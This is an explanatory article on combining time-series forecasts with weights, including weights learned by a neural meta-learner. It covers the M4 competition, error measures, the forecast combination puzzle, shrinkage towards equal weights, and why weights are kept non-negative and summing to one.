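# Combining forecasts with weights learned by a neural network

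## What are base forecasters, combination weights and a meta-learner?

Forecast combination means forecasting the same quantity with several methods and merging the results into one forecast. The idea took hold in 1969, when Bates and Granger worked out how to weight two forecasts to minimize the variance of the combined forecast's error. In the review *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) report that 13.8% of forecasting papers in the Web of Science in 2021 were about combination. People combine forecasts mostly because they cannot tell in advance which method will suit a given series. A supermarket chain with a hundred thousand sales series also cannot inspect each one by hand, so researchers have begun to train neural networks that output a separate set of weights for each series.

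A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a shop's monthly sales $y_1, \dots, y_T$, where $T$ is the latest month. Forecasting means estimating the next $H$ values, $y_{T+1}, \dots, y_{T+H}$, where $H$ is called the horizon. A base forecaster is any method that produces such estimates from the history. The naive method repeats the last value. Simple exponential smoothing averages all past values, with weights that shrink as the values get older. ARIMA predicts the next value from a linear mix of recent values and recent errors, usually after replacing the series with its month-to-month changes. A base forecaster can also be fitted to many series at once. In *Retail sales forecasting with meta-learning*, Ma and Fildes (2020) combined methods fitted to one product's sales with methods fitted to many products together.

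The pool is the set of base forecasters available for combination, and $M$ is their number. Felici and Sudoso (2023), in *Optimizing accuracy and diversity*, took nine from a standard package for the statistics language R. Their combined forecast for step $h$ is the weighted sum

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = w_1\hat{y}_{1,T+h} + w_2\hat{y}_{2,T+h} + \dots + w_M\hat{y}_{M,T+h}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_M = 1, \qquad \text{every } w_i \ge 0,$$

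where $\hat{y}_{i,T+h}$ is the forecast of base forecaster $i$ and $w_i$ is its combination weight. The two conditions on the right make the sum a convex combination. A network usually meets them through softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive ones that add up to one. In this basic form each base forecaster keeps one weight for the whole horizon, so the calculation fits in one line of matrix algebra: put the forecasts in a table $\mathbf{F}$ with $H$ rows and $M$ columns, and the combined forecasts are $\mathbf{F}\mathbf{w}$.

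Simple averaging and model selection are special cases of the formula. Simple averaging sets every weight to $1/M$, while model selection sets one weight to 1 and the rest to 0.

### An example with three forecasters

Suppose three base forecasters, A, B and C, predict 100, 110 and 130 for next month, and the true value turns out to be 112. Their errors are 12, 2 and 18. Model selection does well if it picks B and badly otherwise. The simple average is 113.3, and its error of 1.3 is smaller than any of the three because the low forecasts from A and B offset the high one from C. In real data, simple averaging often does as well as carefully estimated weights or better, which is called the forecast combination puzzle.

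Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 would have given exactly 112 (20 + 66 + 26). So would weights of 0.6, 0 and 0.4, which leave out B, the most accurate of the three. We can't tell from one outcome which set of weights is better. More outcomes from the same series would help, but a yearly series may hold only a dozen observations, which is very little data for estimating three weights, let alone nine.

A meta-learner is a model that gets around the shortage by training on many series. For any given series, it outputs how much each base forecaster should count. It is called "meta" because it learns about forecasting methods and when they work, while the base forecasters learn about sales or temperatures. It need not be a neural network. *FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) used XGBoost, which builds a large collection of small decision trees. If many short, strongly seasonal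 series in the training data were forecast best with a lot of weight on B, the meta-learner will also give B a lot of weight for a new series of that kind, even though the new series is too short to justify the choice by itself.

### The two phases

The procedure has an offline phase, in which the network learns, and an online phase, in which it supplies weights for new series. (Ma and Fildes call them "meta-learning" and "meta-forecasting".)

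Suppose a monthly series has 120 observations and the forecast horizon is 18 months. In the offline phase, the researchers hide the last 18 months, fit every base forecaster to the first 102, and have each one forecast months 103 to 120. The 102 months of history, the table of forecasts and the 18 actual values make up one example in the meta-training set. The researchers repeat this for thousands of series. The network takes in each history, or summary statistics calculated from it, and outputs $M$ weights. The weighted sum of the stored forecasts is the combined forecast, and its error is measured against the 18 actual values. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce this error across the whole set.

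In the online phase, the method forecasts a new series whose future values are unknown. The same base forecasters produce forecasts from its history, and the trained network uses that history to compute a weight for each forecaster. The final forecast is the weighted sum of the base forecasts. In the example above, weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 would give 20 + 55 + 39 = 114.

Testing such a system fairly requires a third stretch of data. Felici and Sudoso withheld the final $H$ observations of every series from both the base forecasters and the network, and used them only to score the finished system. The training and test phases can use the same series at different dates, or different series. Ma and Fildes trained on 83,944 examples and tested on 36,194 without assuming that the same products appear in both, since shops change their assortments quickly. They required only that the base forecasters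 be given histories of the same length in both phases.

The base forecasters are already trained when the network receives their forecasts, and the network never changes them. It cannot change C's forecast of 130 to 125; it can only give that forecast less weight. Cawood and van Zyl (2022), in *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies*, call this late model fusion, where the separate models are trained first and then combined "without further modification". In early fusion, the parts are joined before training and learn as a single model. Wang and colleagues likewise restrict their review to forecasts from "separate and non-interfering" models.

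Because the base forecasters are separate from the meta-learner, the pool can contain anything that outputs numbers, including old statistical code that can't be trained jointly with a neural network. Researchers can also compute the forecasts once, store them, and try many network designs on them. Felici and Sudoso point out that most of the computing time goes into fitting the base forecasters offline. They describe the online phase as light, which is true of the network, but every base forecaster still has to run on each new series. Using a pool of nine therefore takes roughly nine methods' worth of computation, even when the network gives most of them almost no weight.

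### The M4 competition

Much of the evidence on learned weights comes from one collection of data. The M4 competition, the fourth in a series founded by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, ran from January to May 2018, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. Entrants received the histories of 100,000 real series and had to forecast how each one continued. The organisers had drawn the series at random from a database of 900,000, mostly from business and economics. Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis (2020), in *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods*, give the make-up:

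| Frequency | Number of series | Horizon | Shortest history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 13 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 16 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 42 |
| Weekly | 359 | 13 | 80 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 | 93 |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 | 700 |

Yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95% of the total, and many later papers, Felici and Sudoso's among them, use only those.

The M4 organisers also shifted series upward where necessary so that no value falls below 10, and they left out low-volume series and intermittent ones, which have many zeros (Häußer, 2026, *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting*). Good results on M4 are therefore weak evidence of how well a method forecasts, for example, demand for spare parts that sell twice a year.

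### How to score a forecast

M4 ranked its entrants by a score built from two error measures. The first is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, sMAPE. It divides each miss by the average of the actual and the forecast value, then averages over the horizon and expresses the result in percent:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{200}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|y_{T+h}-\hat{y}_{T+h}|}{|y_{T+h}|+|\hat{y}_{T+h}|}$$

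sMAPE penalizes a forecast that is too low slightly more than one that is too high by the same amount, although Häußer writes that it treats positive and negative errors equally. When the true value is 112, a forecast of 100 scores 11.3% and a forecast of 124 scores 10.2%, because the larger forecast also increases the denominator.

The second is the mean absolute scaled error, MASE, which Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed because percentage errors blow up when the data contain zeros. It divides the average miss by the average change in the series' own past:

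$$\text{MASE} = \frac{1}{D}\cdot\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|\hat{y}_{T+h}-y_{T+h}|,\qquad D=\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=1}^{T-m}|y_{t+m}-y_t|$$

Here $m$ is the length of the seasonal cycle, which is 12 for monthly data, 4 for quarterly, 24 for hourly, and 1 for yearly, weekly and daily data. The denominator $D$ is the average error on the history of the seasonal naive method, which repeats the value from one cycle earlier.

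Suppose the series in the running example has differed on average by 4 from its value in the same month a year earlier. The five candidate forecasts then score as follows.

| Forecast | Value | Miss | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 12 | 11.3% | 3.00 |
| B | 110 | 2 | 1.8% | 0.50 |
| C | 130 | 18 | 14.9% | 4.50 |
| Simple average | 113.3 | 1.3 | 1.2% | 0.33 |
| Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 112 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

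A forecast with a MASE above 1 is often still reasonable, because the numerator covers forecasts up to $H$ steps ahead while the denominator covers changes over only one cycle. On yearly data, MASE compares errors up to six years ahead with one-year changes.

The overall weighted average, OWA, joins the two measures. It compares a method with Naive2, which removes the seasonal pattern from a series, repeats the last value and puts the pattern back:

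$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\overline{\text{sMAPE}}}{\overline{\text{sMAPE}}_{\text{Naive2}}}+\frac{\overline{\text{MASE}}}{\overline{\text{MASE}}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right)$$

The bars denote averages over all series. Naive2 has an OWA of exactly 1, and lower is better. According to *Neural forecasting at scale* (2021), an OWA of 0.90 means about 10% more accurate than Naive2. Papers sometimes confuse the two reference methods. For example, Cawood and van Zyl describe the MASE denominator as the error of Naive2, but their formula is the seasonal naive one given above.

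The order of averaging and dividing can change the result considerably. The M4 rule, as given in *Forecasting with sktime* (2020), averages the errors over all series before dividing by Naive2's average. If a method's MASE is 0.5 against 1 for Naive2 on an easy series, and both score 10 on a hard one, averaging first gives 10.5/11, or 0.95. Dividing first gives ratios of 0.5 and 1, which average to 0.75. Felici and Sudoso use the official version to report results and the series-level version to judge which base forecasters did well on a given series.

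Averaging over all series also means that the large groups have the most influence on the result. M4's benchmark, Comb, was the simple average of three kinds of exponential smoothing. *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) reports that Comb's OWA on the 414 hourly series was 1.556, far worse than Naive2, but this barely changed its overall score. Across all 100,000 series, Comb had an sMAPE of 12.555 against 13.564 for Naive2, and a MASE of 1.663 against 1.912. The ratios are 0.926 and 0.870, and their average, the overall OWA, is 0.898.

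The winner of the competition reached an OWA of 0.821, less than 0.08 below that of Comb, a plain average of three textbook methods. Later gains of 0.01 should be read against that gap. Cawood and van Zyl count 61 methods in the comparison, and Agathangelou and colleagues report that only 17 of them beat Comb.

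## Why is a simple average of forecasts so hard to beat?

Comb's good result in M4 fits a long record of simple averages doing well. Elliott and Liao (2025) note in *Combining Forecasts* that Bates and Granger saw simple averages do better than their estimated weights in 1969. In 2015, Green and Armstrong reviewed 32 papers comparing simple and complex combinations and concluded that complexity usually harmed accuracy, according to Lee and Lee (2026) in *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization*. Consensus Economics, a company that sells combined economic forecasts, uses simple averages. The success of simple averages is odd because equal weights are one of the options, so the best possible weights can't do worse. For two base forecasters, a few lines of algebra give the best weights.

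### The best weights for two base forecasters

Suppose two base forecasters are unbiased, meaning that their errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ average zero over time. The errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$. Give the first forecaster weight $w$ and the second $1-w$. Because the weights sum to one, the combined error is $we_1+(1-w)e_2$, which also averages zero, and its variance is

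$$V(w)=w^2\sigma_1^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_2^2+2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the Bates and Granger formula:

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

If two forecasters' errors have standard deviations of 1.2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the first forecaster should get a weight of (1 − 0.6)/(1.44 + 1 − 1.2) ≈ 0.32. The combined forecast then has an error variance of 0.87, compared with 0.91 for equal weights and 1.00 for the better forecaster alone. Averaging therefore achieves more than two thirds of the possible improvement over the better forecaster.

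The variance also changes slowly near the best weight. In this example $V(w)=0.87+1.24\,(w-0.32)^2$, so weights between 0.15 and 0.5 do better than the simple average and weights outside that range do worse.

Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, gives the version for any number of forecasters. Put the variances and covariances of the errors in a matrix $\Sigma$. The best weights are

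$$\mathbf{w}^*=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Equal weights are exactly optimal whenever all the rows of $\Sigma$ have the same sum. With two forecasters this just means equal variances, but with more forecasters many different patterns of correlation satisfy it. The formula can also produce negative weights. In the example, the first weight would turn negative if the correlation rose above 0.83.

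### What it costs to estimate the weights

Nobody knows the true variances and correlation, so people estimate them from past errors. This is the same as regressing $e_2$ on $e_2-e_1$ and using the slope as the weight. Like any regression slope, the weight is imprecise when there is little data. With 12 past errors, the estimated weight in the example has a standard deviation of about 0.24, so about a third of the time it falls below 0.08 or above 0.56.

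On average, this imprecision adds about $0.87/T$ to the error variance, where $T$ is now the number of past errors. With 12 past errors it adds 0.07, nearly twice the 0.04 that perfect weights would gain over the simple average. The added variance equals that gain at about 22 past errors. The shortest M4 series have fewer observations than that, and fitting the base forecasters uses most of them.

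Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, blame this estimation error for the whole pattern, based on a small simulation and a second look at an earlier study by the economists Stock and Watson. Their results also support a popular piece of advice, which is to ignore the correlation when estimating the weights. The formula then becomes $\sigma_2^2/(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)$, which gives 0.41 in the example. That is the wrong weight, but the estimate varies much less from sample to sample. Large-sample approximations for normally distributed errors give these expected error variances:

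| Past errors | Equal weights | Full formula, estimated | Correlation ignored, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.910 | 0.944 | 0.899 |
| 24 | 0.910 | 0.907 | 0.889 |
| 60 | 0.910 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| 120 | 0.910 | 0.878 | 0.882 |

The full formula becomes the best choice only after about 70 past errors. With fewer, a slightly wrong weight that changes little does better than the correct formula applied to noisy estimates.

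### Explanations of the puzzle

According to Lee and Lee, the name "forecast combination puzzle" comes from Stock and Watson's *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (2004). They forecast economic growth in seven countries, using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. A predictor that worked in one period or country could fail in another, and on average the forecasts based on single predictors did worse than a model that used only past growth. Combinations of these forecasts often beat that model, and the most successful ones, such as the mean, reacted least to how well each forecast had done recently. If a forecast's past accuracy is a poor guide to its future accuracy, weights based on past accuracy won't be good even when that accuracy is measured perfectly.

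Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) point out in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the derivation of the optimal weight treats it as a fixed number. An estimated weight depends on the data, so it can be correlated with the forecasts, and this can make the combination biased even when every forecast in it is unbiased. Suppose the estimated weight on A is 0.6 whenever A's forecast is 10 above B's, and 0.2 whenever it is 10 below. The combined forecast is then 6 above B's in the first case and 2 below it in the second. If the two cases are equally common, the combination is 2 too high on average, although A and B are both right on average. Claeskens and colleagues show that the variance is also higher than with fixed weights. The "optimal" combination is therefore not guaranteed to beat equal weights.

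Estimation error can only explain the puzzle if the gain from perfect weights is small, as Elliott points out. If perfect weights halved the error, rough estimates of them would still beat the average. Elliott and Liao worked out how large the gain can be. They compare the percentage by which averaging is worse than the true best weights with

$$\frac{M-1}{T},$$

which is the expected percentage cost of estimating $M-1$ free weights from $T$ past errors under the best conditions for least squares. In the two-forecaster example the gain is 4.5%, and $1/T$ falls below that after 22 past errors, as before. With nine forecasters and 100 past errors, the gain has to exceed 8%.

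To see what gains are realistic, they used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists have predicted the US economy every quarter since 1968. They formed 6,648 groups of three economists who had all forecast real GDP in more than 40 of the same quarters. On the data used for estimation, the fitted weights always did better than averaging, as they must. On new data, averaging did better in about half of the groups. The economists had similar error variances, and their errors were positively correlated. In a similar exercise, Elliott found only one negative correlation among 1,229 pairs. This is unsurprising, because forecasters tend to miss the same recessions.

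Elliott and Liao then drew thousands of random covariance matrices with equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights. The gain from perfect weights was below 5% in the vast majority of cases. With seven forecasts and 100 past errors, nearly all the gains were smaller than the expected loss of accuracy from estimating the weights, and with 200 past errors 90% still were. Averaging does worst when the best weights drop a group of near-identical forecasts and average the rest, because a simple average gives each near copy as much weight as any other forecast.

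These results depend on the restrictions. When Elliott and Liao allowed negative optimal weights, estimated weights often beat the average. With four forecasts and 100 past errors, the error variance was 1.52 for estimated weights and 1.58 for the average. When the optimal weights could not be negative, the average did better, with a variance of 1.53 against 1.56. Assuming equal variances is also reasonable for a panel of professional economists but doubtful for a pool of statistical methods. On an hourly electricity series, for example, a method that ignores the daily cycle will be far worse than one that models it.

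Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, distinguish "combining for adaptation", where one forecaster is clearly best and the aim is to match it, from "combining for improvement", where the aim is to beat every individual forecaster. Using a method suited to one situation in the other can itself produce the puzzle. They recommend including the simple average among the candidate forecasts so that the procedure can fall back on it.

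Adapting the weights helped in *From Many Models, One* (2026). Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li forecast US GDP growth with a pool of neural networks that differed in their random settings, and updated the weights as results came in. One of their best rules, Follow-the-Leader, gives all the weight to the network with the smallest total error so far. Its squared error was substantially lower than that of conventional combinations. Their theoretical guarantees for this rule depend on a clear gap between the best forecaster and the runner-up, and there is mostly no such gap among the economists in the survey.

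A test that finds no significant difference between a simple average and optimized weights may be too weak to detect one. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that when two combinations use the same base models, the variability in those models can hide even large differences caused by the weights.

### What changes with a meta-learner

Smith and Wallis, Claeskens and colleagues, Elliott, and Elliott and Liao all study how to estimate one fixed set of weights for one target from that target's limited history, and they measure success by squared error. A meta-learner produces different sets of weights for many targets. It is also usually trained to minimize a different error measure, such as the absolute errors used in M4's scores, for which the Bates and Granger formula isn't exactly right.

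Pooling makes $T$ much larger. If all 95,000 yearly, quarterly and monthly M4 series shared the same best weights, estimating eight free weights from them would add almost no error. But shared weights may barely improve on the simple average. If half of all series look like the example above, and in the other half the second forecaster is the noisier one by the same amount, the best weight on the first forecaster is 0.32 in one half and 0.68 in the other. The best single weight is then 0.5, so the simple average is the best shared combination, with an error variance of 0.91.

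A meta-learner that could tell the two kinds of series apart would have an error variance of 0.87. If it classified 80% of series correctly and used a weight of 0.32 or 0.68 accordingly, the variance would be 0.90. At 60% accuracy it would be 0.93, which is worse than averaging. However, training a network to minimize the combined error moves its weights closer to equal when it can't classify series reliably. At 80% accuracy, the best weights are 0.39 and 0.61. At 60%, they are 0.46 and 0.54, and the error variance is 0.908, just below that of the simple average. A well-trained network that can't tell series apart therefore ends up close to equal weights.

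Elliott and Liao's limit on the gain still applies within each series. If the base forecasters have similar variances and make mostly the same mistakes, even perfect weights for every series will improve on the simple average by only a few percent. A meta-learner makes the weights easier to estimate, but it can't make the base forecasters less alike.

A network can still overfit, because it has many parameters and because luck has a lot to do with which forecaster looked best in any one training example. The examples are also not fully independent. Ten thousand monthly series that all end in the same 18 months contain the same recession or boom, and a network trained on them may learn to give more weight to whichever method happened to suit that period. New series may also differ from the training ones in ways that the network's inputs don't capture. The bias described by Claeskens and colleagues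 can appear too, since the weights and the forecasts both come from the same history. Training on the error of the combined forecast penalizes this bias, but only on the series in the training set.

### Shrinking weights towards equality

Shrinkage means moving estimated weights part of the way towards a safer set, usually equal weights. In the example with 12 past errors, the estimated weight gives an expected error variance of 0.944 and equal weights give 0.910. Moving the estimate two thirds of the way towards 0.5 gives 0.896, which is better than both. The right amount of shrinkage depends on the unknown best weight, so researchers have to choose it using held-out data. Recent work has mostly chosen the amount for one target at a time, without pooling series as a meta-learner does.

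Diebold and Shin's "egalitarian Lasso" from 2019 is a well-known version. It penalizes the total absolute distance of the weights from $1/M$, so a weight only leaves equality if doing so reduces the error enough to pay for the penalty. Lee and Lee propose a variation. They start from the simple average and add a term for each forecast's deviation from it:

$$\hat{y}=\bar{y}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\beta_i(\hat{y}_i-\bar{y}),$$

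where $\bar{y}$ is the simple average of the forecasts. If every $\beta_i$ is zero, the result is the simple average. They estimate the $\beta_i$ with penalized regressions or with boosting, which makes thousands of tiny adjustments, each time using the deviation that reduces the error most.

This was tested on five monthly US economic series from 1960 to 2019, with 119 forecasts for each series. Each forecast came from a regression on a single predictor. The weights came from 480 months of data, and the test covered the final 120 months. The table shows each method's squared error relative to that of the simple average, so a value below 1 means the method beat the average. Both shrinkage columns use boosting.

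| Target | Plain least squares, 1 month ahead | Shrunk towards equal weights, 1 month | Same, 3 months | Average plus deviations, 1 month | Same, 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 1.631 | 0.976 | 0.984 | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| Consumer prices (CPI) | 2.064 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.883 | 1.005 |
| Consumer prices (PCE) | 1.516 | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.866 | 1.014 |
| Industrial production | 1.539 | 0.945 | 0.944 | 0.985 | 0.961 |
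| Unemployment rate | 1.175 | 0.930 | 0.941 | 0.877 | 0.948 |

Plain least squares did badly, often worse than the 25% (118/480) that Elliott and Liao's rule predicts under ideal conditions. Lee and Lee's method had the largest gains one month ahead, but these mostly disappeared at three months. Shrinking directly towards equal weights gained less but was more dependable, beating the simple average in 14 of the 15 combinations of target and horizon, compared with 10 for theirs. The choice of estimator also matters a lot. With Lasso instead of boosting, Lee and Lee's method did worse than the simple average on four of the five series at two months ahead.

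The safer set need not be equal weights. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, shrink towards weights $s_i$ that they calculate from each forecaster's past accuracy. In its simplest form, their method picks non-negative weights that sum to one and minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i^2(\hat{y}_i-\bar{y})^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}(w_i-s_i)^2.$$

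The first sum reduces the weight of forecasts far from the current consensus. The second pulls the weights towards $s_i$, more strongly when $\lambda$ is larger. For the earlier forecasts of 100, 110 and 130, whose average is 113.3, setting $\lambda=0$ would give weights of about 0.06, 0.91 and 0.04, because 110 is by far the closest to the average. If $\lambda$ is high, a forecaster with a good record can keep a large weight despite disagreeing with the others.

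Su and colleagues tested an average of six versions of this method on forecasts of Walmart sales from the M5 competition. They combined forecasts from the top 5 to 50 teams, using three weeks of results to set the weights and the fourth to test them. Their scaled squared-error score was 2.26% better than the simple average with 5 teams and 6.22% better with 50. A regression with unconstrained weights was 24% worse than the average with 5 teams and 554% worse with 20. The test is narrow because it covers only one week and 154 series, which are overlapping totals of the same sales. The researchers also chose the teams from the final leaderboard, which reflected their results in the test week, though this helps the simple average too.

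On the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to 2025, Su and colleagues' method beat the simple average by 4.08% for GDP growth, 5.73% for changes in unemployment and 2.53% for inflation. Three methods that weighted the economists only by their past accuracy did worse than the simple average in eight of nine comparisons. They suggest that this may be because economists keep joining and leaving the survey, which makes their past records less reliable.

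## Why are the weights kept non-negative and summing to one, and how does softmax do it?

The worst results so far came from weights that were free to take any value. In the Walmart test, a regression with such weights had more than six times the error of the simple average. Most combination methods avoid this by requiring that the weights sum to one and that none be negative. The first rule mainly prevents bias, and the second prevents extreme forecasts. Both rules also exclude some weights that would have done better.

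### Why the weights sum to one

Write each base forecast as the true value plus an error, $\hat{y}_i = y + e_i$. The error of the combined forecast is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\hat{y}_i - y = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i e_i + \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i - 1\Big)\,y.$$

If the weights sum to one, the last term disappears and the combined error is a weighted sum of the base errors, so fixed weights applied to unbiased forecasts give an unbiased combination. If the weights sum to 0.95, the forecast for a series at 112 is 5.6 too low even when every base forecast is perfect. These errors also follow the series, so a run of high months produces a run of large errors. Diebold recommended making the weights sum to one in 1988 for this reason, according to *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025).

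Weights that sum to one also make the combination work the same way at any level of the series. If every value and every base forecast rises by 1,000, the same weights give a combined forecast that is 1,000 higher. This matters because the meta-learner uses one network for a series at 20 and a series at 20,000.

Requiring the weights to sum to one doesn't help when the base forecasts share a bias. If every method forecasts 10% too high, weights that sum to about 0.91 would be better. In 1984, Granger and Ramanathan suggested another remedy, adding a constant to the regression that estimates the weights. The constant removes the average error on the fitting data, whatever the weights sum to.

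### What non-negativity adds

Weights of 5 and −4 sum to one. If they multiply forecasts of 110 and 100, the combined forecast is 150. With non-negative weights as well, the combined forecast always lies between the lowest and the highest base forecast. Its error is limited too, because

$$\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i e_i\Big| \le \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i |e_i|.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the individual misses, so the combination never does worse than the worst base forecaster. This holds for any non-negative weights that sum to one, including bad weights the network outputs for a series unlike its training data.

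Convex weights are also easy to interpret, which Felici and Sudoso give as an advantage. A weight of 0.3 means that the forecaster supplies 30% of the final forecast. A forecaster with a small weight isn't necessarily inaccurate, because a near copy of it may already have a large weight. If two base forecasters always produce the same number, only the sum of their weights affects the result, so weights of 0.3 and 0.3 give the same forecast as 0.6 and 0.

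The third benefit is less overfitting. Suppose two forecasters have error standard deviations of 1.1 and 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The Bates and Granger formula gives the first a weight of about −0.38 and the second 1.38, which lowers the error variance from 1 to only 0.98. With 12 past errors, the estimated weight has a standard deviation of about 0.83, which adds 0.08 to the variance, nearly five times the possible reduction. It takes about 58 past errors for the added variance to fall to the size of that reduction. Setting the negative weight to zero here gives up very little accuracy and avoids a lot of estimation noise.

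Zou and colleagues also explain this using a result that Jagannathan and Ma published in 2003. The best non-negative weights are the same as the unconstrained weights for an altered covariance matrix, with smaller variances and covariances for the forecasters that would otherwise have negative weights. Requiring non-negative weights therefore works like the shrinkage methods in the previous section, except that it only has an effect when a weight would fall below zero.

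### What the rules cost

Now suppose the error standard deviations are 2 and 1 and the correlation is 0.8. The best weights are −1/3 and 4/3, which give an error variance of 0.8. If the weights can't be negative, the best choice is to ignore the first forecaster, which gives a variance of 1, or 25% more.

The noisier forecaster is useful because it tends to make the same mistakes as the better one, only larger. When its forecast is 3 above the better forecast, the better forecast is about 1 too high on average. The best combination therefore starts from the better forecast and moves away from the noisier one by a third of the gap. If the noisier forecast is 113 and the better one is 110, the combination is 109. This lowers the variance by 0.2. Estimating the weights from twelve past errors adds back only about 0.07, so the combination is still more accurate than the better forecast alone,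 unlike in the previous example.

With two forecasters, the worse one's best weight is negative when the correlation between their errors exceeds the better one's error standard deviation divided by the worse one's. That threshold is 0.5 in this example and 0.91 in the one before. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, conclude that negative weights arise when people combine highly correlated forecasts with similar variances, and that the estimated weights then vary a lot. They write that the usual practice of ignoring negative weights or setting them to zero "has its merits, but it is not optimal".

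A compromise is to allow negative weights down to some limit. Hsiao (2019), in *Forecast Combination with Truncation of the Negative Weights*, tried this on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, whose errors are highly correlated. Limited negative weights did better than both equal weights and non-negative weights in five of six cases. This is weak evidence because it comes from one master's thesis on one survey.

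The constraints can increase the error of a single forecast. In the running example, the base forecasts were 100, 110 and 130. If the outcome is 95, no convex combination can reach it, and the closest one puts all the weight on A and misses by 5. Weights of 1.5, −0.5 and 0 would give exactly 95 (150 − 55), but they would miss by 17 if the outcome were 112, as before.

The outcome often falls outside the range of the forecasts when forecasters make similar errors. If two unbiased forecasters have normally distributed errors with correlation $\rho$, the true value falls between their forecasts with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. That is 50% for uncorrelated errors but only about 20% for a correlation of 0.8. With three forecasters, all correlated at 0.8, it is 31%. A larger and more varied pool covers more outcomes, but if no method anticipates a recession, the combination can at best match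 the least wrong forecast.

The overfitting argument is weaker for a meta-learner, which could learn a modest negative weight from thousands of series, but the limit on the worst error still matters just as much.

### How the rules compare in tests

Zou and colleagues compared five sets of allowed weights: any weights at all, weights that sum to one, weights between 0 and 1, weights that meet both rules, and weights whose squares sum to one. Narrowing the set never improves the fit to the training data, and it generally increases bias and reduces variance. Their upper limit on the expected squared error is infinite for unrestricted weights and for weights that only have to sum to one, and finite for the other three sets. For weights between 0 and 1 with no rule about the sum, the limit grows with the number of forecasters. These limits are loose, so they show how large the error could be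 rather than how large it usually is.

They then ran simulations in which a target depended on 42 predictors plus random noise with a variance of 1. Each base model used only three or four of the predictors. Least squares on 10,000 observations set the weights. These are the squared errors on new data when the predictors are independent of each other:

| Predictors | Base models | Any weights | Sum to one | Between 0 and 1 | Both rules |
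|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No shared predictors | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 6.18 |
| Normal | Shared predictors | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.55 | 6.60 |
| Extreme values common | No shared predictors | 21.9 | 24.6 | 20.6 | 25.2 |
| Extreme values common | Shared predictors | 483.1 | 397.0 | 22.6 | 28.7 |

Convex weights did very badly in the first two rows, mostly because of the set-up. Each base model forecasts only the part of the target that its own few predictors explain, so the right combination adds the forecasts up, with a weight near 1 on each. In a normal forecasting pool, every method forecasts the whole value, so adding up nine sales forecasts of about 110 would give 990. The first two rows are therefore weak evidence about combining time series forecasts.

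The last row is more relevant because its models share predictors and so make similar forecasts, as ARIMA and exponential smoothing often do. In that row, weights that could be negative gave errors more than ten times as large as convex weights did, even with 10,000 observations. Restricting each weight to between 0 and 1 prevented this, and also requiring the weights to sum to one made the error somewhat larger. The evidence for non-negativity is therefore better than the evidence for summing to one. The main reason for summing to one is to keep the combined forecast at the level of the series, but the target in these simulations averages zero, so weights that sum to 0.9 or 1.1 cause no bias.

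Zou and colleagues advise against choosing a rule out of habit. They suggest splitting the data into three parts, fitting the base models on the first and the weights on the second under each rule, measuring the errors on the third, and choosing the rule with the shortest prediction interval. This requires a long history, which most M4 series don't have.

Felici and Sudoso tested convex weights on real series. They used constrained least squares, which Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone had proposed in 2015 for combining survey forecasts. It picks the weights with the smallest squared error on a series' own past, subject to both rules, and it learns nothing from other series. They compared it with the simple average of the same nine methods on M4 and on data from road traffic sensors in California. The table gives OWA, for which lower is better:

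| Data | Simple average | Constrained least squares |
|---|---|---|
| M4 yearly | 0.949 | 0.946 |
| M4 quarterly | 0.916 | 0.912 |
| M4 monthly | 0.911 | 0.909 |
| Traffic, daily | 1.267 | 1.017 |
| Traffic, hourly | 0.975 | 0.507 |

The gains are tiny on M4, but the score almost halves on the hourly traffic data. The pool includes the naive method and a random walk with drift, which both continue from the last value in a straight line. Straight lines are poor forecasts of 24 hours of traffic, yet the simple average gives these two methods 22% of the weight. The traffic series also have 180 or 360 observations each, more than many M4 series have.

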